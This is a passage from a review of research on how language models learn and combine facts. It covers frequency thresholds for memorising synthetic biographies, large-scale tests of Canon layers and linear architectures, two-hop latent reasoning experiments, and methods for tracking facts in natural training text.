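To test this, the researchers divided 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and made the biographies 1% of the text. The threshold frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, fairly close to the measured one.

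This explanation assumes that the model has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had thresholds, but they were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. Biographies of the 10,000 people in the largest run contain roughly 0.6 million bits, a tiny fraction of what a model that size can hold. The largest models may have just needed more training. Even for the 70-million-parameter model, the training needed grew so steeply as r fell that the experiments don't show whether it would never learn some facts or would learn them extremely slowly.

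If learning depends on frequency, discarding some people should help a model learn more, because those who remain appear more often. At a ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. When the researchers kept 720,000 of them, it correctly answered 39.8% of questions about all 1.28 million, although the training text never mentioned 44% of them. When they kept 800,000, accuracy was 1.2%.

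I estimate from the number of passes that each person appeared about once every 360 million tokens in the successful run and about once every 400 million in the failed one.

The 70-million-parameter model began to learn people who appeared about once in 100 million tokens. The larger model began to learn people at a frequency roughly three to five times lower, not the nearly eight times lower that the measured exponent predicts. So although the threshold is sharp, its position is hard to predict even from one generated corpus to another.

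Two further checks used real facts. For PopQA, the researchers used a Wikipedia page's monthly views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears on the web, and found the popularity above which each model answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models generally had lower cut-offs, roughly following a power law. This supports the direction of the effect but does not show that a threshold exists, because accuracy that rises smoothly with popularity would also cross 60% at some point.

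The other check used Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, with ten paraphrases of each. At a ratio of 0.1, a 410-million-parameter model learned four times as many facts when the researchers discarded half of the biographies. Adding short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, which amounted to 30% of the original tokens, increased the number of facts learned 20-fold. This is better evidence that the mechanism applies to natural text, although the paraphrases made the text more repetitive than usual.

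Real training sets are also less uniform. The researchers expect thresholds to blur when a dataset mixes facts of varying difficulty, though each fact could still have its own threshold. The ratios they used, 0.1 to 0.45, are far higher than in practice. Less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, come from Wikipedia.

### Predictions tested on a trillion tokens

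Allen-Zhu tested whether small synthetic tasks can predict which model designs work best on natural text. The predictions came from models with at most 100 million parameters. To check them, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC. The largest models cost roughly $100,000 each to train.

Most of the predictions concern Canon layers, which mix neighbouring tokens, and three linear models: gated linear attention (the simplest), Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. An earlier attempt with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had been mostly inconclusive:

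| Prediction | 100 billion tokens | 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | no clear gain | held in every matched comparison |
| Among linear models, Canon layers help the simplest most and Mamba2 least | not visible | held |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | differences within the noise | held |
| Linear models are worse at finding information in the prompt | visible but less convincing | held |
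| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly | no model could follow two links | still no visible difference |

At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The retrieval problem also appeared. When a prompt stated five people's birth years among 500 tokens of unrelated text, the linear models found the right year 72% to 98% of the time, while Transformers did so at least 99.5% of the time.

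For the last prediction, Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within 5 points of guessing. Since hardly any model could do the task, it can't show which design learns it faster.

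These results weaken the case for dismissing a synthetic finding when a modest experiment on natural text fails to reproduce it. Canon layers showed no clear benefit at 100 billion tokens but a consistent one at 1 trillion or more, though Allen-Zhu can't say whether the extra tokens or the better corpus made the difference.

The evidence is limited partly because the same researcher, Allen-Zhu, made the predictions, designed the Canon layers and ran the tests. Another item on the list of confirmed predictions, a more efficient output gate for linear models, rests on runs on synthetic and natural data that the paper doesn't report. There is also a risk of counting every agreement as a success and blaming every null result on an insensitive test. A reversal would have been a clear failure, and one partial reversal occurred at 1.3 billion parameters, where Mamba2 scored 2 to 3 points lower on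 MMLU during the second half of training with Canon layers than without them. Allen-Zhu released the code and results for all 64 runs, so other researchers can check the comparisons.

The predictions also concern model designs rather than how models store facts. The closest link to the biographies is the earlier finding that linear models with Canon layers stored about 40% more factual knowledge than Transformers. In the large runs, the two best linear designs with Canon layers averaged slightly higher than the matching Transformers across 13 knowledge and commonsense benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, they averaged 68.0 and 68.2, compared with 67.7 for the Transformer. This agrees with the direction of the earlier finding, but benchmark scores can't confirm the 40% figure.

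### Two links learned from natural text

Large models trained on natural text can often answer two-hop questions that models trained on generated text fail. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of Wikidata facts about popular entities, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?". They tested each model only on chains for which it knew every fact, and turned off written reasoning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, but at most 12% of questions with four or more links. By contrast, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, models that knew 97% of individual facts scored about 1% on two-hop questions.

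One explanation is that natural text sometimes states the answer. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. But a web page can mention two entities together even if Wikidata doesn't link them. An article about *Jaws* could easily give Steven Spielberg's year of birth, and Detkov and colleagues don't describe searching the training text for such passages.

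Another explanation is that natural text gives models practice at joining facts. Phrases such as "the director's hometown" require a model to look up a fact about someone the text hasn't just named. The steep fall in accuracy is consistent with both explanations, since recall should fail on long chains because entities four links apart rarely appear together, and joining facts over longer chains takes far more practice.

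Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this more directly by teaching invented facts to models that had already been trained. Their first experiment used 693 chains of two invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to join the facts. They then tested four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, on the other 243 chains. All four did well when they could write out the middle step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

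Two changes to the experiment produced some success. In one, Balesni and colleagues put both links in the same training document, and Llama 3 answered some of the two-hop questions correctly. They suggest that the model could then take a shortcut by connecting the first entity directly to the last.

The other change was to invent only the first link. The researchers taught Llama 3 facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. Llama 3 had learned the second link, who created Scala, from natural text. Over 17 sets of facts, it knew only about 65% of the second links and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No web page could have connected an invented person to Scala's creator, so Llama 3 can't have recalled a stated answer.

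Balesni and colleagues find the contrast surprising and don't explain it. The contrast fits the earlier experiments on symbols, in which ordinary Transformers eventually learned to use a fact they hadn't practised combining as the first link, but never as the second. In the successful experiment, the first fact was new and the second was about a well-known language, so the model may have had practice using the second fact from natural text. In the failed experiment, both facts were new. A researcher could test this explanation by putting a familiar fact first and an invented one second. If the explanation is right, the model should fail again.

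Natural text therefore seems to supply at least some of what the generated corpora lacked, but nobody has shown whether the essential part is practice, related facts on the same page, or something else. The failure in generated corpora is real, but it doesn't imply that models trained on the web can't join two facts from memory.

Scale also matters. None of Allen-Zhu's models could reliably follow two links stated in the prompt, even after training on a trillion tokens. The three models that Detkov and colleagues highlight, which are much larger and have had further training, answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names. The tasks differ, but a failure at 8 billion parameters is a poor guide to what larger models can do.

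### Tracking facts in natural text

Researchers who want natural text and a record of what a model has seen have two main alternatives. The first is to annotate a natural corpus, as Gottesman and colleagues did for English Wikipedia, which came to 3.6 billion tokens. They used hyperlinks, a program that matches names to Wikidata entries, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. This identified about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities and took five days on eight H100 chips. They then trained 12 models on the corpus and saved about 4,000 intermediate versions, so a researcher can look up which entities had appeared in a model's training data by any point in training.

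The annotations record what a passage mentions, not which facts it states, so a passage that names both Spielberg and 1946 may not say that he was born that year. Researchers also can't vary one thing at a time. Common facts differ from rare ones in their wording, their age and the number of related facts, so a correlation with frequency doesn't prove that frequency is the cause. The corpus could still help with the two-hop problem, because a researcher could choose questions whose first and last entities never appear in the same passage and see whether models can answer them. However, models of this size may know too few facts for a good test.

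The second alternative is to insert controlled text into otherwise natural training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run to save compute. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies of memorisation, forgetting and related topics, and all five produced similar results. The model scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for the same model without the insertions.

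In one of the new experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted texts about fictional entities into the training data. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts in these texts and adjusted how often they would appear. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about these facts correctly. The texts made up only about 0.01% of the training data, far below the mixing ratios at which models failed to learn biographies. The model could still learn from them because a small set of facts can appear often even at a low ratio. The adjustment ensures that the model learns something, but it makes the effect of frequency harder to measure, since the program showed the model more of the facts it was slow to learn.

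Another experiment replaced 0.09% of the text with synthetic arithmetic word problems. The model became better at such problems, including some that needed slightly more steps than any in training. Earlier researchers had seen the same in GPT-2 models trained only on these problems, so this result from a purely synthetic corpus also held in mostly natural text.

Experiments that share a training run could affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this by briefly training a partly finished model on the data from one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects, though the check didn't suit one of the ten experiments. They also tested the method on standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to one science test raised the score on a harder version by 6.2 points. Brief training may still miss interactions that build up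 over a full run. Sharing a run also suits only small changes, since replacing a fifth of the text with biographies would alter everything else the model learns.

The cost rises quickly as the text becomes more natural and the models larger:

| Approach | What the researcher can list | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic task | everything in the text | 10 to 128 H100 hours per run |
| Biographies mixed with web text | the biographies | 256 A100 hours for 410 million parameters and 32 billion tokens |
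| Annotated Wikipedia | mentions of each entity | 960 H100 hours for the annotation |
| Insertions into a natural run | the inserted text | about 1,600 H200 hours for 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens |
| Large natural run | no individual facts | 7,000 to 40,000 H200 hours for 1 trillion tokens |

The figure for insertions is estimated from the computing time Allen-Zhu reports for larger runs. The three kinds of chip also differ in speed, so only the large differences in the table are meaningful.

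### Which claims carry over

Claims that something can happen are the most likely to hold for natural text. Experiments on a generated corpus can prove that a model can memorise a fact without being able to use it, and one clear example in natural text is then enough to show that the problem exists there too. For example, Balesni and colleagues note that researchers have observed failure on reversed questions in models trained from scratch on synthetic text, in models fine-tuned on invented facts and in models trained on natural data. It is much riskier to extend claims that something can't happen, because natural text may contain what the researcher left out, as the two-hop experiments suggest.

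The direction of an effect also often carries over to natural text. Recall improves with model size and with how often a fact appears in both synthetic and natural corpora, and most of Allen-Zhu's rankings of designs held at a much larger scale. But the direction can change when the effect depends on an unusual feature of the corpus, such as the lack of repetition in Hron and colleagues' training text.

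A threshold found with generated text may also exist for natural text, because any mixture of text involves competition for limited capacity. Its position won't necessarily be the same, since that depends on the model, the other text and the length of training.

Exact numbers are the results that carry over least well to natural text. A model that can store 2 bits per parameter when it trains only on biographies may store almost nothing about the same people when those biographies make up a fifth of its text. Estimates fitted to natural data can be nearly as unreliable. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* uses PopQA results from 30 models to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed, at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.
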